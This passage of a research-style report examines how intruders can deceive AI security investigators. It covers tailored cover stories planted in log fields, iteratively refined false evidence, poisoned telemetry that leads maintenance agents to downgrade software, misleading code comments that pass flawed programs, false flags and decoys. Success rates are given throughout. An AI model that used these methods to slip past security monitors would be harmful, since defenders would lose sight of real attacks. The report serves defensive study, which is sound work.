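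This matters for deception because maintaining a belief is easier than changing one, at least in human commanders, according to the U.S. Army manual. An investigator that already expects most odd activity to be routine needs only a plausible reason to treat an attack as routine too.

### Cover stories fitted to the case

Canale tested what such a reason adds on 46 attacks whose records included a field the intruder could write to. A second language model, playing the attacker, wrote a short text for those fields, received only the verdict, and tried again if the case stayed open.

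Without planted text, Flash-lite had closed 19 of the 46 cases. Of the other 27, it closed 6 at the first attempt (22 per cent), 10 within four attempts and 15 within eight (56 per cent). To limit costs, Canale tested Gemini 4 on 28 cases with up to four attempts each. Gemini 4 had closed 4 of these without planted text. It closed 4 of the remaining 24 (17 per cent) at the first attempt and none after that.

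A single attempt misled flash-lite in 6 of 27 cases and Gemini 4 in 4 of 24, which is too close to show which model resists one attempt better. Further attempts misled flash-lite in more cases but gained nothing against Gemini 4. Including the cases they closed unaided, flash-lite closed 34 of 46 attacks and Gemini 4 closed 8 of 28. Planted text doubled Gemini 4's errors, but its error rate without planted text was much lower than flash-lite's.

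Some of the successful texts cited a support ticket number or said that a particular team had approved the activity. Others made a program look like a routine health check or attributed an action to automated testing. These excuses closely resemble the legitimate activities listed in the prompt. Listing those activities was reasonable because most alerts are harmless, but it may have made the excuses more believable.

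Some of flash-lite's later closures may have been luck. A model's verdict can change when almost any text in a record changes, and in Canale's separate test of planted instructions, the background rate of such changes was about 10 per cent. If every new text had an independent one-in-ten chance of getting a case closed, at least one of eight attempts would succeed 57 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly flash-lite's result. But the real chance of a lucky closure is probably lower, because verdicts change in both directions, and flash-lite's success rate at the first attempt was about twice the background rate. Luck also fits Gemini 4's results poorly, since a one-in-ten chance would have produced about six closures in the 60 attempts after the first round, and there were none. Repeating the test with harmless filler text would show how much of the effect comes from the stories.

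A second test suggests that the content does matter. Canale replayed all 227 of the attacker's texts, including the failures, to the version of Qwen3-4B trained on labelled examples. This model closed 28 per cent of the cases both with no planted text and with fixed instructions, but between 36 and 40 per cent with the texts written for the two Gemini models. These texts therefore had a modest effect on a model they were not written for.

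Most attempts failed. Flash-lite called the case malicious after 85 per cent of them and Gemini 4 after 81 per cent. Many of those cases would have received that verdict anyway, since Canale had excluded the ones that the models closed without the attacker's help. Still, an intruder who keeps trying new stories on a live system will usually be reported, and the attempts leave suspicious records. Canale also counted closed cases rather than attacks that disappeared altogether. In a complete system that limited what the model could close, the same attacker made none of its seven target attacks disappear.

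### Why instructions failed where reasons worked

Planted instructions sometimes worked against the attacker. When Canale put them in every available field, flash-lite closed one case that it would otherwise have left open, but left open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 labeled cases malicious when it encountered the planted text.

The likelihood ratios from the worked example help to explain this. An honest log entry almost never contains a sentence telling security software how to classify it, so a model that declines to obey such a sentence can still treat it as evidence of an intruder. Honest records do often contain reasons, however. Engineers write justifications for emergency access, and real debugging tools have descriptive names. A competent cover story can't be distinguished from an honest record by its wording, and the model in Canale's basic version could not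 look up a ticket or ask the team that had supposedly given its approval.

Training is another likely cause. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the order to ignore earlier instructions is a well-known target of safety training. Their simple simulated analyst, based on earlier research, predicted that direct orders would hide 92 per cent of malicious log entries from a model with no special precautions, but none of these orders worked on the real model, GPT-4o mini. Developers can train a model to recognise a few stock phrases, but a plausible reason can be worded in many ways.

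### Evidence revised until nothing contradicts it

Canale's attacker wrote a line or two at a time. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, studied longer and more carefully prepared evidence, using false news claims instead of logs. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write 4,800 false claims based on genuine articles in eight subject areas, including health, technology and sport. The claims had three levels of difficulty. The easy ones contradicted well-known facts, while the hard ones stayed close to the original article but changed its logic or left out important context.

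Copies of GPT-4.1 then produced supporting evidence in three roles. A planner drafted several items for each claim. Over several rounds, a reviewer looked for anything in an item that conflicted with common knowledge, and a refiner rewrote the item to remove the conflict while keeping its false message. The resulting evidence was hard to disprove because, for example, it relied on an unnamed expert or a supposed leak.

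Wan and colleagues asked each model to rate its belief in a claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The average ratings for the hard claims were as follows.

| Model | Claim alone | With first drafts | After one revision | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
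| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-Turbo, reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-Turbo, no reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

The first drafts of the evidence had almost no effect on the models' belief ratings, and slightly lowered GPT-5's. A single revision raised every model's rating from disbelief to above the midpoint of 3. When the models classified hard claims as true or false, refined evidence reduced their accuracy by between 43.8 and 82.5 per cent in relative terms. A model that had judged 90 per cent of the claims correctly would judge about 51 per cent correctly after the smallest reduction and 16 per cent after the largest.

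A single refined item of false evidence produced most of the effect, raising GPT-5's average rating by 85 per cent. Wan and colleagues also asked the models 800 practical questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, with and without the false evidence. With it, GPT-5 changed 29 per cent of its recommendations and Qwen2.5 72B changed about 38 per cent, often replacing cautious advice with riskier advice.

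Reasoning did not make Qwen-Turbo harder to mislead. When it worked through the problem in writing before answering, its ratings with refined evidence were 23 per cent higher on average than in its ordinary mode, although both modes had started with nearly the same ratings. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are good at building on the premises they are given, and so favour coherent evidence instead of questioning it. That would be the same preference for coherence that makes misleading deception attractive, but they tested only one model in both modes and did not test the explanation.

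They also conclude that larger models are more susceptible, because Qwen2.5 72B gave higher ratings than the 32B version. The table only weakly supports this. The 72B model already rated the hard claims higher with no evidence, and the refined evidence raised its rating by 1.29 points, compared with 1.79 for the 32B model. Size seems to have made the model more credulous in general but less responsive to the deception.

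### From news claims to logs

The ratings are not necessarily alarming, because a careful reader with the same information might also have been persuaded. Human experts who examined the evidence judged 89.5 per cent of the items credible. The models had only the claim, the evidence and what they remembered from training, and most detailed reports that people read are honest. Some increase in belief was therefore reasonable, but the models' belief rose too much for evidence they could not check.

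An automated investigator is usually harder to mislead, because a false story has to agree with records that the intruder did not write. Many cover stories also make claims that someone can check, such as a ticket number that should appear in the company's records. Wan and colleagues' refiner, by contrast, removed anything that a reader could disprove. Log fields are also short, which leaves little room to cite an invented expert.

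These advantages help only if the investigator uses them. A model that receives a fixed set of records and cannot search is in much the same position as the models that rated the news claims. Even an investigator that does search may find false pages that an intruder planted among the results.

The method of preparing the evidence applies to real intrusions more directly than the percentages do. The reviewer and refiner revised the evidence until GPT-4.1 raised no more objections, without querying the models they were trying to deceive. The evidence then misled two other OpenAI models and models from two other developers. An intruder could likewise test a cover story on any capable model before using it, without access to the victim's investigator. This may not take much skill, since one round of revision produced most of the improvement. However, the models in these tests date from 2025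 or earlier, and Canale's results for Gemini 4 suggest that newer ones may be harder to sway with a short text.

### False measurements and harmful repairs

A deceived triage model leaves an intruder alone, but a deceived maintenance agent can do some of the intruder's work. Companies use such agents in AIOps (AI for IT operations). The agents read telemetry, the measurements and log messages that a computer system produces about itself, then diagnose and repair faults with little human supervision.

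Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues published the first security analysis of these agents, *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (USENIX Security 2026). They found that manipulated telemetry could lead an agent to the wrong diagnosis and a harmful repair. In one example, which the security writer Bruce Schneier highlighted in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025), an agent replaces a piece of software with an older version that has a known weakness.

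This is misleading deception in Daniel and Herbig's full sense, because the agent believes one false diagnosis and carries out the corresponding repair, which benefits the deceiver. Leaving the agent unsure would not achieve this, since an agent considering five possible faults might do nothing or ask for help. The intruder needs to know what repair a given fault will prompt, but much of that knowledge is in ordinary technical manuals.

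Agents that work over many steps also keep notes, and a false claim can gain credibility once it is in them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a failure called authority collapse, in which software that condenses an agent's memory keeps a claim but drops the information about who made it and how far to trust it. The paper cites tests in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The tests did not involve security logs, but an investigator could face the same problem. It might read that an unknown user gave maintenance as the reason for a command, and twenty steps later have only a note that maintenance was under way.

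### Blaming the wrong culprit

General suspicion doesn't protect a model against a false flag, because a false flag leaves the attack visible and only shifts the blame to someone else. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) included a false-flag task in a broad test of models on threat intelligence, the work of identifying attackers and predicting what they will do.

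They scored the task with F1, which combines the share of false flags the model found with the share of its false-flag calls that were correct. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both shares are high. GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.679. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.501 and Gemini 2.5 scored 0.486. Seven models trained specially for cybersecurity did no better as a group, with scores from 0.286 to 0.582.

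The best F1 score, 0.679, may not reflect any skill, depending on the mix of cases. If half the cases were false flags, a program that answered "false flag" every time would find all of them and be right half the time, for an F1 of 0.67. The low scores are also hard to interpret, because a model can lose points either by missing false flags or by suspecting genuine evidence, and only the first kind of error is a success for a deceiver.

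GPT-5 scored higher when it had to link an attack to a known group, with an accuracy of 0.892. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, so the gap between the two scores means little by itself. The gap would fit a model that recognises a particular attacker's marks well but is poor at checking whether someone else might have left them. The comparison software in the Olympic Destroyer case had the same limitation when it matched the forged header to Lazarus.

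Meng and colleagues' analysis of errors supports the same conclusion. In one example, a security agent attributed suspicious traffic from a financial network to QakBot, a well-known malicious program, because some of the technical traces looked similar. The traffic actually came from the infrastructure of another program, IcedID. The agent made this mistake without anyone planting false evidence. Deliberate reuse of another group's traces misled general-purpose models in only 2.8 per cent of cases and specialised agents in 0.9 per cent. But these percentages cover all the tasks, most of which gave no opportunity for such an error, so they are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a competent false flag.

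### Planted comments that failed

An experiment published in February 2026 found that a plausible falsehood does not always mislead a model. It tested eight models on code review, in which a model reads a program and looks for security flaws. Programmers can leave comments in a program for human readers, and the computer ignores them when it runs the code. The experiment used eight kinds of comment, from harmless remarks to elaborate deception. Planted comments saying that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the models' verdicts, and any differences were small enough for chance to explain.

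In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) got almost the opposite result with comments in the same kind of task. They used 125 coding tasks based on real flaws that can crash a program when it tries to use a missing memory address. Four automated reviewers built on language models identified the flaw when the code had no planted comment. After an attacking model added comments without changing the code itself, each reviewer passed more than 90 per cent of the flawed programs, and one passed all of them.

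One difference is what the comments claimed. A statement that auditors have approved a program does not address any particular flaw, and auditors can miss things, so a reviewer that sees the flaw has little reason to dismiss it. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker read the reviewer's explanation, found the assumption it depended on, and supplied a false claim that would make the code safe if it were true. The claim was usually about something outside the code shown, so the reviewer could not easily check it. Comments that imitated a careful security analysis or reported invented results from testing tools worked best.

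The number of attempts also differed. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker began with up to ten comments for each program and could revise all ten in each of five further rounds, which allowed up to 60 attempts. One success was enough. If a reviewer independently changed its verdict on 5 per cent of attempts, whatever the comment said, at least one of 60 attempts would succeed about 95 per cent of the time. Without a success rate for each attempt, we cannot tell from the headline figure whether the reviewer is easily misled or only slightly unreliable and attacked many times.

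The attacks may have succeeded partly because the reviewers were old or small models. Two reviewers used Qwen models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the others used GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. But weak models alone cannot explain the result, because when Wu and Nita-Rotaru tried a simple comment on the same reviewers, without tailoring or revising it, it succeeded far less often. Tailoring, repetition or both accounted for much of the difference, which agrees with Wan and colleagues' finding that no first draft succeeded.

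The amount of planted text may matter too. Cloudflare, a company that runs websites and small programs for its customers, tested seven models on 100 malicious or abusive scripts. SecurityBrief Asia's *Cloudflare warns of AI code review prompt injection* (2026) reports that the attacks' success depended more on the ratio of deceptive comments to code than on blunt manipulation. Cloudflare was studying prompt injection, so its results apply only indirectly to false claims. According to Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), the company began the study after finding real scripts on its platform that tried to manipulate its detection systems in this way.

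A simple falsehood is probably more likely to mislead a model that is reading logs than one that is reviewing code. The code under review contains the flaw, so a careful enough reader can find it even if the comments are misleading. A log may record that someone used emergency access at two in the morning, but the entry looks the same whether that person was an engineer or an intruder, and often the only stated reason is the one they typed. Pandey and Bhujang's notes from a supposed administrator were not tailored to the model's reasoning, yet some still worked after a warning that field contents were untrusted. Each note also contained an instruction, which may partly explain this result.

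Tailoring requires feedback, which an intruder in a real network may not get. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker could read the reviewer's reasoning after every attempt, and Canale's could at least see the verdict. A real intruder has to guess the verdict from whether anyone reacts, and by then a failed story may already have led an analyst to the intrusion. Canale's first-round results, about one success in five, are the closest available measurement for an intruder who has one attempt and no copy of the investigator to practise on.

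## What does a model do when the evidence supports several explanations?

An intruder who doubts that one false story will convince the investigator can plant traces of several. In the stolen-files example, some records might implicate the employee and others a faulty backup job, alongside the genuine traces of the outsider. The investigator may then pick one explanation anyway, spend its budget on false leads, or pass the case to a human. Military planners use ambiguity-increasing deception to delay an opponent and scatter its effort. A model that picks one explanation shows neither effect, but it can still be wrong.

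### Answering when the evidence settles nothing

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) measured how often models answer questions that nobody can answer reliably. Each of 40 cases asked whether a share would close higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin toss. The model could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Searches returned nothing about the future, so declining was the right choice.

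Twelve models answered 6.5 per cent of the time when given only the question, 14.8 per cent when also given two prices, and 54.0 per cent when given a full panel of the indicators that traders use. The rate fell to 3.5 per cent when the panel belonged to a different asset, so whether the models answered depended on what the panel contained.

In another test, on 24 market events, Aggarwal replaced the figures with ones for the same asset from an earlier date and adjusted the new figures to agree with one another.

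| What the models saw | How often they answered |
|---|---|
| Short panel, genuine | 24.5% |
| Full panel, genuine | 37.6% |
| Full panel, six indicators false | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every figure false | 36.8% |

False figures prompted answers as effectively as genuine ones, which is unsurprising because the models could not have detected the substitution, but they were wrong to answer at all. The result suggests that an intruder can prompt a verdict with evidence that looks relevant, even if it is uninformative. In a test with seven models, the share of answers also rose with the number of indicators, from zero with none to 5.4 per cent with two, 32.1 per cent with four and 50.0 per cent with seven.

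More material made the models readier to decide, which is the opposite of what ambiguity-increasing deception is supposed to do. But Aggarwal's panels were uninformative and did not present conflicting explanations. The models seem to have followed the recent price trend, and different models gave the same answer to the same case 90 per cent of the time. The same models might be more hesitant if half the records in a log pointed to an employee and half to a machine.

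The models also often answered without being confident. Under Aggarwal's definition, a model that put the chance of a rise at 52 per cent had answered. Counting only probabilities at least 15 points from 50 reduces the 54.0 per cent to 7.5. The evidence affected whether the models answered much more than it affected their confidence. Their average distance from 50 grew only from 4.7 points with the bare question to 7.7 with the full panel.

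Whether that hedging protects a company depends on how its software uses the answer. Canale's confidence threshold of 0.7 would have kept an alert open after a low-confidence verdict. Software that keeps only the verdict would treat a near-guess as a decision. The confidence score can also be worthless. Canale's small models were trained on labelled cases that all had a confidence of 0.9, and they then output 0.9 for every answer.

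The models behind this average differed widely. In the test with false figures, three Claude models accounted for most of the effect. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 4.2 per cent of the time with the short panel, 62.5 per cent with the full one and 70.8 per cent when six indicators were false. Two OpenAI models and Google's Gemma answered nearly every time, whatever they saw. Four models never answered, although one of them mostly produced output that Aggarwal's software could not read. A model's behaviour in one test also did not reliably predict its behaviour in another. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 12.5 per cent of the time with the full panel here, but 86.1 per cent of the time in a set of questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather.

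The models could usually tell that the question was unanswerable when told to consider it. When Aggarwal told them to classify the question before acting, they called it unpredictable 90 per cent of the time and then almost never answered. A one-paragraph instruction of this kind cut the overall rate of answering from 54.0 to 10.2 per cent, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6 per cent.

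Aggarwal also trained a small model to decline, using 540 invented cases, mostly about things like dice, coins and timers. It then declined all 40 of the original questions. The training worked only when the required format let the model reason before answering. With a rigid format, the model from one training run answered all 48 unanswerable questions it received. Triage software often requires a fixed format too, because other programs have to read the verdict.

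### How an undecided case ends in one answer

An intrusion, unlike a future share price, has already happened, and some record may show what happened. Declining to answer is therefore not always right for an investigator, which might do better to keep looking. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* is closer to this situation because its questions could be answered from the right text.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models received a question, a hint suggesting a wrong answer, and text of varying usefulness. When the text was on topic but did not settle the question, models that gave a definite answer chose the hinted one 58.6 per cent of the time if the hint was hedged and 81.8 per cent if it was confident. With partial evidence, these figures fell to 29.5 and 53.2 per cent. Across all 26,665 responses, including those where the text was decisive, the models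 abstained in 17 per cent and failed to settle on a single answer in only 1 per cent.

A security case contains many possible hints, such as the name of the rule that raised the alert, an analyst's first guess or a remark in a field the attacker controls. If the evidence is otherwise balanced, one of these hints could decide the verdict. The intruder may not have planned this, and may not know which explanation the model chose. But the agreement between Aggarwal's models suggests that the choice could be predictable. An intruder could then test the planted evidence on another model, as with a cover story, and keep the version that leads the model to choose a harmless explanation, which would make the ambiguous evidence misleading.

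An intruder who can't predict which explanation the investigator will choose can still make it more likely to choose a harmless one. Suppose the investigator finds three explanations equally plausible, two hostile and one harmless. If it picks one at random in half of such cases and escalates the rest, it closes a sixth of all these cases as harmless. If the intruder adds two more equally plausible harmless explanations, so that three of the five are harmless, the share rises to 30 per cent.

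Careful reasoning about probabilities does not fully solve this problem. An investigator that gave equal probability to ten explanations, eight of them harmless, would have little idea what had happened but would be 80 per cent sure that it was harmless. That is enough to close the alert under Canale's threshold. Evidence can therefore mislead an investigator about whether an event was harmless even while leaving its cause unclear. Allowing for forgery, as in the earlier example, would help because all eight harmless explanations might come from the same intruder.

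### Effort spent on decoys

Much of the evidence on wasted effort comes from experiments in which defenders deceive attacking models. Security teams have long planted decoys, such as fake password files or servers. No legitimate user needs them, so anyone who touches one is probably an intruder. A decoy can simply give the attacker another lead to follow, without containing any instructions.

In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) built 11 small websites, each with a security flaw that a model had to exploit to recover a hidden string. They then added 14 traps to the pages, one at a time, without changing the flaw or the solution. The traps included fake files, decoy administrator pages and a false example of what the hidden string looked like. The researchers reported results for the five sites that models solved most often without traps.

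Models that succeeded despite the traps typically needed 20 more turns (calls to the model) and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. A successful run without traps took about 10 to 30 turns and 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, so the traps roughly doubled the work. One fake error page added 39 turns to a task that Google's Gemma 4 31B normally finished in about 10, though Gemma still solved it in all five attempts.

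Traps that pointed to a false objective or a tempting file reduced the number of successes by GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, by about half to two-thirds. Gemma, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-OSS visited decoys in 39 to 57 per cent of the runs with traps. DeepSeek visited them most but usually left after about four steps, and it succeeded as often in those runs as in runs where it avoided them. GPT-OSS stayed for about 14 steps. It succeeded in 28 per cent of the runs in which it visited a decoy and 65 per cent of the others. Some of that gap may exist because a model that is already stuck has more time to visit a decoy.

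Several of these traps included a mild instruction to check a particular page, so they were not pure decoys. Some of the most damaging traps used this wording. The false example of the hidden string contained no command, yet DeepSeek's successes on one site fell from four in five to two in five when it was present. With only five attempts per combination, that difference could be chance. Golinelli and colleagues also did not test harmless text of the same length for comparison, though their traps were short.

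Tracebit, which sells decoys, tested more elaborate ones in a simulated company with about 300 resources on Amazon's cloud service. The attacking model began with limited permissions and had two hours to steal data, run code or gain more privileges. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports 773 runs with seven models and nine techniques, at roughly ten runs per combination. Tracebit also gave each model a control run without the new techniques.

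One technique gave the attacker encrypted material to crack in stages. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, then took an average of 31 minutes to reach its first success instead of 4, but it still succeeded in all ten runs. With all nine techniques in place, OpenAI's Astra averaged 81 minutes per run instead of 9. Its running cost rose from $5.55 to $21.77, and it completed 1.1 objectives instead of 2.4. Across all seven models, completed objectives fell by 91 per cent.

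That last figure doesn't measure ambiguity, because the nine techniques included one meant to persuade the model to disclose its access and intentions, which is closer to prompt injection, and a fake security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. When the report was the only technique used, 2 of 40 runs by four models reached any objective, compared with 39 of 40 without it. Some models treated the report as true and stopped early. The report is misleading deception because it replaced a correct belief about the targets with a specific false one. The encrypted material is a better example of wasted effort, and it slowed the attacker without stopping it.

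### Decoys that fail to distract

A decoy may attract a model without distracting it from real weaknesses. *Honeyquest* (2024) tested for both effects in 47 people, who read listings of files, web requests and similar material and marked the lines they would attack. They fell for traps about 37 per cent of the time, and the traps made them about 22 per cent less likely to find a real weakness.

Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai gave the same kind of questionnaire to 21 models, and the company summarised the results in *Hacking the Hackers*. The models answered 174 queries and made 10,962 decisions in total. They fell for 78.5 per cent of the traps, and the rate for individual models ranged from 61 to 92 per cent. They also found 77.6 per cent of the real weaknesses, while the people found 44 per cent. The traps had no statistically detectable effect on how often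 the models chose the real weakness. Horizon3.ai attributes this to a model's ability to pursue the bait and the real target at once.

As the security writer hrbrmstr (2026) notes in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, each model answered a fixed prompt in a single turn, with no tools or memory. Marking an extra line used up no searches, so the questionnaire could not show what happens when a false lead competes with a true one for a limited number of searches. Golinelli and colleagues' results suggest that leads do compete this way once the model has to follow each one.

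Suspicion did not help much either. When a model mentioned a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked one 73.4 per cent of the time. The lack of any penalty may again explain part of this, and some models may have identified one trap and fallen for another. In one of the company's examples, Kimi K2.5 correctly dismissed two decoy lines and then attacked a planted server address on the line above.

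Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, where the attacker could use tools and wrote a final report. They tested ARTEX, an attack program built on language models, and told it to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. On 30 of 120 tasks, ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine. In five of those 30 reports, it also labelled another item a decoy. An investigator facing several planted explanations could make the same mistake by rejecting one and trusting another.

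Models can also be too suspicious. hrbrmstr cites an earlier Tracebit study in which just telling attacking models that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. Horizon3.ai's results seem to conflict with this, and nobody has yet isolated the reason. Perhaps doubt matters more in a long task, where a model may abandon a real lead it distrusts, than in a questionnaire, where it makes a single judgement.

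A decoy's position also matters. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) used decoys with no hidden instructions. A small model had to export protected records from a mock service, where a debugging page leaked a genuine key. The decoys nearby were a fake backup file and an old interface, which in one version returned endless pages of results. The model took the genuine key and exported the records in six requests without visiting any decoys. Ghifiardi ran only one session with each version, but the sessions show that an attacker with a working route has no reason to explore.

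Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model, 20 in each of three conditions. The model exported the records in every session when the page leaked the real key, and in none when Ghifiardi removed the page. When the page offered a fake key, the model never exported the records, but it used the key in 19 sessions and so revealed itself. The fake key exposed the attacker once it was on the route the attacker was already taking, but it prevented no more thefts than removing the page did.

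In a single separate run, the bait also misled a model that was playing a legitimate user and was not trying to break in. The model already had the correct key from its instructions, but it visited the debugging page, chose the key it found there instead, and lost its access.

### When the deceived model is the investigator

An attacking model gets better feedback than an investigator does. An attacker can test a stolen password by trying it, and Golinelli and colleagues' models could submit the hidden string to a service that checked it. An investigator has no such way to confirm that it has named the right culprit. A false lead that DeepSeek abandoned after four steps might remain plausible to an investigator until the end of the case.

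The attacker also needs only one way in, while an investigator has to rule out other explanations. Ghifiardi's model could ignore the decoys because it already had a key. An investigator that finds signs of a stolen password can't ignore evidence that the employee was copying the files, since both explanations may fit the same records. It also can't benefit from choosing every option, as the models in the questionnaire did, because a list of three possible culprits doesn't establish who was responsible.

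These differences make an investigator more vulnerable to false leads, but the intruder is in a weaker position than the defenders in these experiments. Tracebit could arrange an entire cloud environment around its traps, while an intruder can write to only some of the records and risks attracting attention by doing so. A company can leave a fake password file in place for years at almost no risk, but an intruder who imitates an employee's theft and a broken backup job creates more unusual activity for the detection software to notice.

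The studies also set different limits on turns or time. Golinelli and colleagues allowed up to 200 turns, and Tracebit allowed two hours. A trap typically added 20 turns to an attacker's run, which is twice the maximum that Tsegai and colleagues allowed for a single triage investigation.

False leads can quickly exhaust an investigator's limited searches. Suppose one record would settle the case, only one of several equally promising leads points to it, and checking a lead takes two searches. An investigator with ten searches can check five leads, so it will always find the record if there are three leads, half the time if there are ten, and a quarter of the time if there are twenty. It would do better by choosing searches that test several explanations at once, such as checking where the employee was when the copying began.

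When the model runs out of searches, the system's rules determine what happens next. If the model must name a cause, it picks one of the remaining explanations, with the risks that Aggarwal measured. If it may escalate, the intruder has created work for a human as well as wasting the model's searches. Golinelli and colleagues also expect that forged log entries marking a problem as resolved could end an investigation too early, which would gain the intruder time.

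These experiments show that models sometimes answer without grounds and often follow false leads, but not how frequently either would happen in an ambiguous intrusion. None of them planted evidence for several culprits and recorded how a security investigator responded.

### Passing the case to a human

Escalating an ambiguous alert at least lets a person see the attack. The cost appears when many alerts compete for the same people.

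Canale measured that competition by ranking alerts from most to least suspicious and calculating the share of attacks that analysts would find before reaching ten false alarms a day. For one detection pipeline, the share fell from 0.62 to 0.32 when Canale multiplied the simulated company's staff and traffic by ten. It fell because each attack had to outrank ten times as much ordinary activity to appear near the top of the list. Computing power was not the problem, since the computation needed to process each event barely changed.

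This pipeline contained no language model, and the added activity was ordinary work, so the result measures the effect of volume, not of planted alternative explanations. The fixed limit of ten false alarms may also exaggerate the effect, because a company ten times as large would probably employ more analysts. The result still shows that attacks can go unnoticed without anyone forming a false belief about them.

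The way software scores alerts can add to the problem. Canale's recommended method reduces the weight of a warning when the rule behind it fires often:

weight = score ÷ (1 + firings per day ÷ 10)

A rule that fires ten times a day has half its full weight, and one that fires 300 times a day has about 3 per cent. This is sensible, because an alert from a rule that fires all the time is weak evidence about any one event. But when the simulated company's staff installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the software's detection rate for attacks by new malicious programs fell from 0.70 to 0.05. An intruder might try to cause a similar drop by setting off a rule repeatedly before the real attack. Canale did not test this, and the preparation could itself expose the intruder.

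Models that could search for more evidence closed fewer alerts, both real attacks and false alarms, so analysts had more to review. With Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, search tools raised the share of all attacks that reached analysts from 30 to 47 per cent, but false alarms rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. With Gemini 4, the share rose from 37 to 41 per cent and false alarms from 3.3 to 9.3 a day. Nobody had planted alternative explanations in these cases, so an intruder who did could increase escalations further.

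More alerts do not always help the intruder. In Canale's complete system, which linked related accounts and machines, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts containing traces of real attacks over three simulated periods, but every one of those attacks still had another alert open. On three new simulated periods, the model left four attacks with no open alert. Still, an intruder who spreads false traces over several accounts may give analysts several chances to notice a problem, and tracing a decoy to its source leads them to the intruder.

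The benefit of escalating a case also depends on how soon someone reads it. If the files leave the network within an hour and an analyst doesn't look at the three possible explanations until the next morning, the intruder has gained all the delay they needed.

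## Does a more thorough investigation protect the model?

The argument that wide searching protects an investigator from a false story holds only if models keep searching and recognise a revealing record when they find one.

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested how models investigate logs of real or simulated attacks mixed with ordinary work. Neither includes records forged to fool the investigator, so any conclusion about deception has to be inferred from how the models handled evidence that wasn't designed to mislead them.

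### Five ways to investigate an alert

Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded logs that included a multi-stage attack. They took 1,247 alerts from this period, 225 from the attack and 1,022 from harmless activity. The April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 investigated every alert under five designs.

Direct-Prompt makes a few searches and answers. ReAct chooses each search based on the previous result. Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote. Self-Refine investigates, criticises its own decision and may revise it. Chain-of-Verification writes checking questions and answers them before reaching a verdict.

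Of the designs tested, Direct-Prompt missed the smallest share of attack alerts, 40.4 per cent, and used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert. Self-Consistency used 28,000 tokens per alert and missed 31 more attacks than Direct-Prompt. Chain-of-Verification used 33,000 and missed 70.2 per cent. The designs differ in more than token use, so these results don't prove that extra computation does harm, but it brought no improvement here.

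The test used only one model and one network, and nearly all the attack alerts came from someone scanning a website. Two detection rules for rejected web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98 per cent of them without any searching. The model couldn't have known this, since a broken link can trigger the same kind of rule on another network. Still, its errors are surprising because the alert itself contained so much of the evidence.

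### When a search finds nothing

Judging from the investigation records, the designs seem to have gone wrong when their searches found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6 per cent of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3 per cent when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0 and 27.6 per cent. For harmless alerts, finding nothing changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points, because the model dismissed nearly all of them anyway.

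An empty result should lower suspicion only if it is more common for harmless alerts than for attacks. Tsegai and colleagues' counts allow a rough check. Across the five designs, the model found nothing and dismissed the alert in 211 of 1,125 investigations of attacks (about 19 per cent) and 937 of 5,110 investigations of harmless alerts (about 18 per cent). The counts leave out alerts that the model escalated after finding nothing, but these were too few to change the comparison much. In this test, an empty result was almost no help in telling attacks from harmless alerts.

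More searches gave the model more chances to get an empty result. ReAct escalated 86.5 per cent of attack alerts when no search came back empty, and 11.9 per cent after two empty results. Part of that fall may be because some attacks were harder to trace. But on the 120 attack alerts where both designs found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct 79. When it had records, ReAct performed about as well as the simpler Direct-Prompt. It did worse overall mostly because it ended up with no records more often.

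With ReAct, the model also averaged fewer successful searches before dismissing an alert (0.92) than before escalating one (1.24), even though a wrong dismissal may never be discovered. Three other designs had the same imbalance. Tsegai and colleagues' own design, AIDA, is meant to reverse it by requiring stronger evidence for a dismissal.

Other agents have treated an empty result the same way GPT-4.1 did. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), a study of investigations in cloud systems, cites earlier work in which agents took the lack of an immediate match as proof that something did not exist.

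### A second look at the same records

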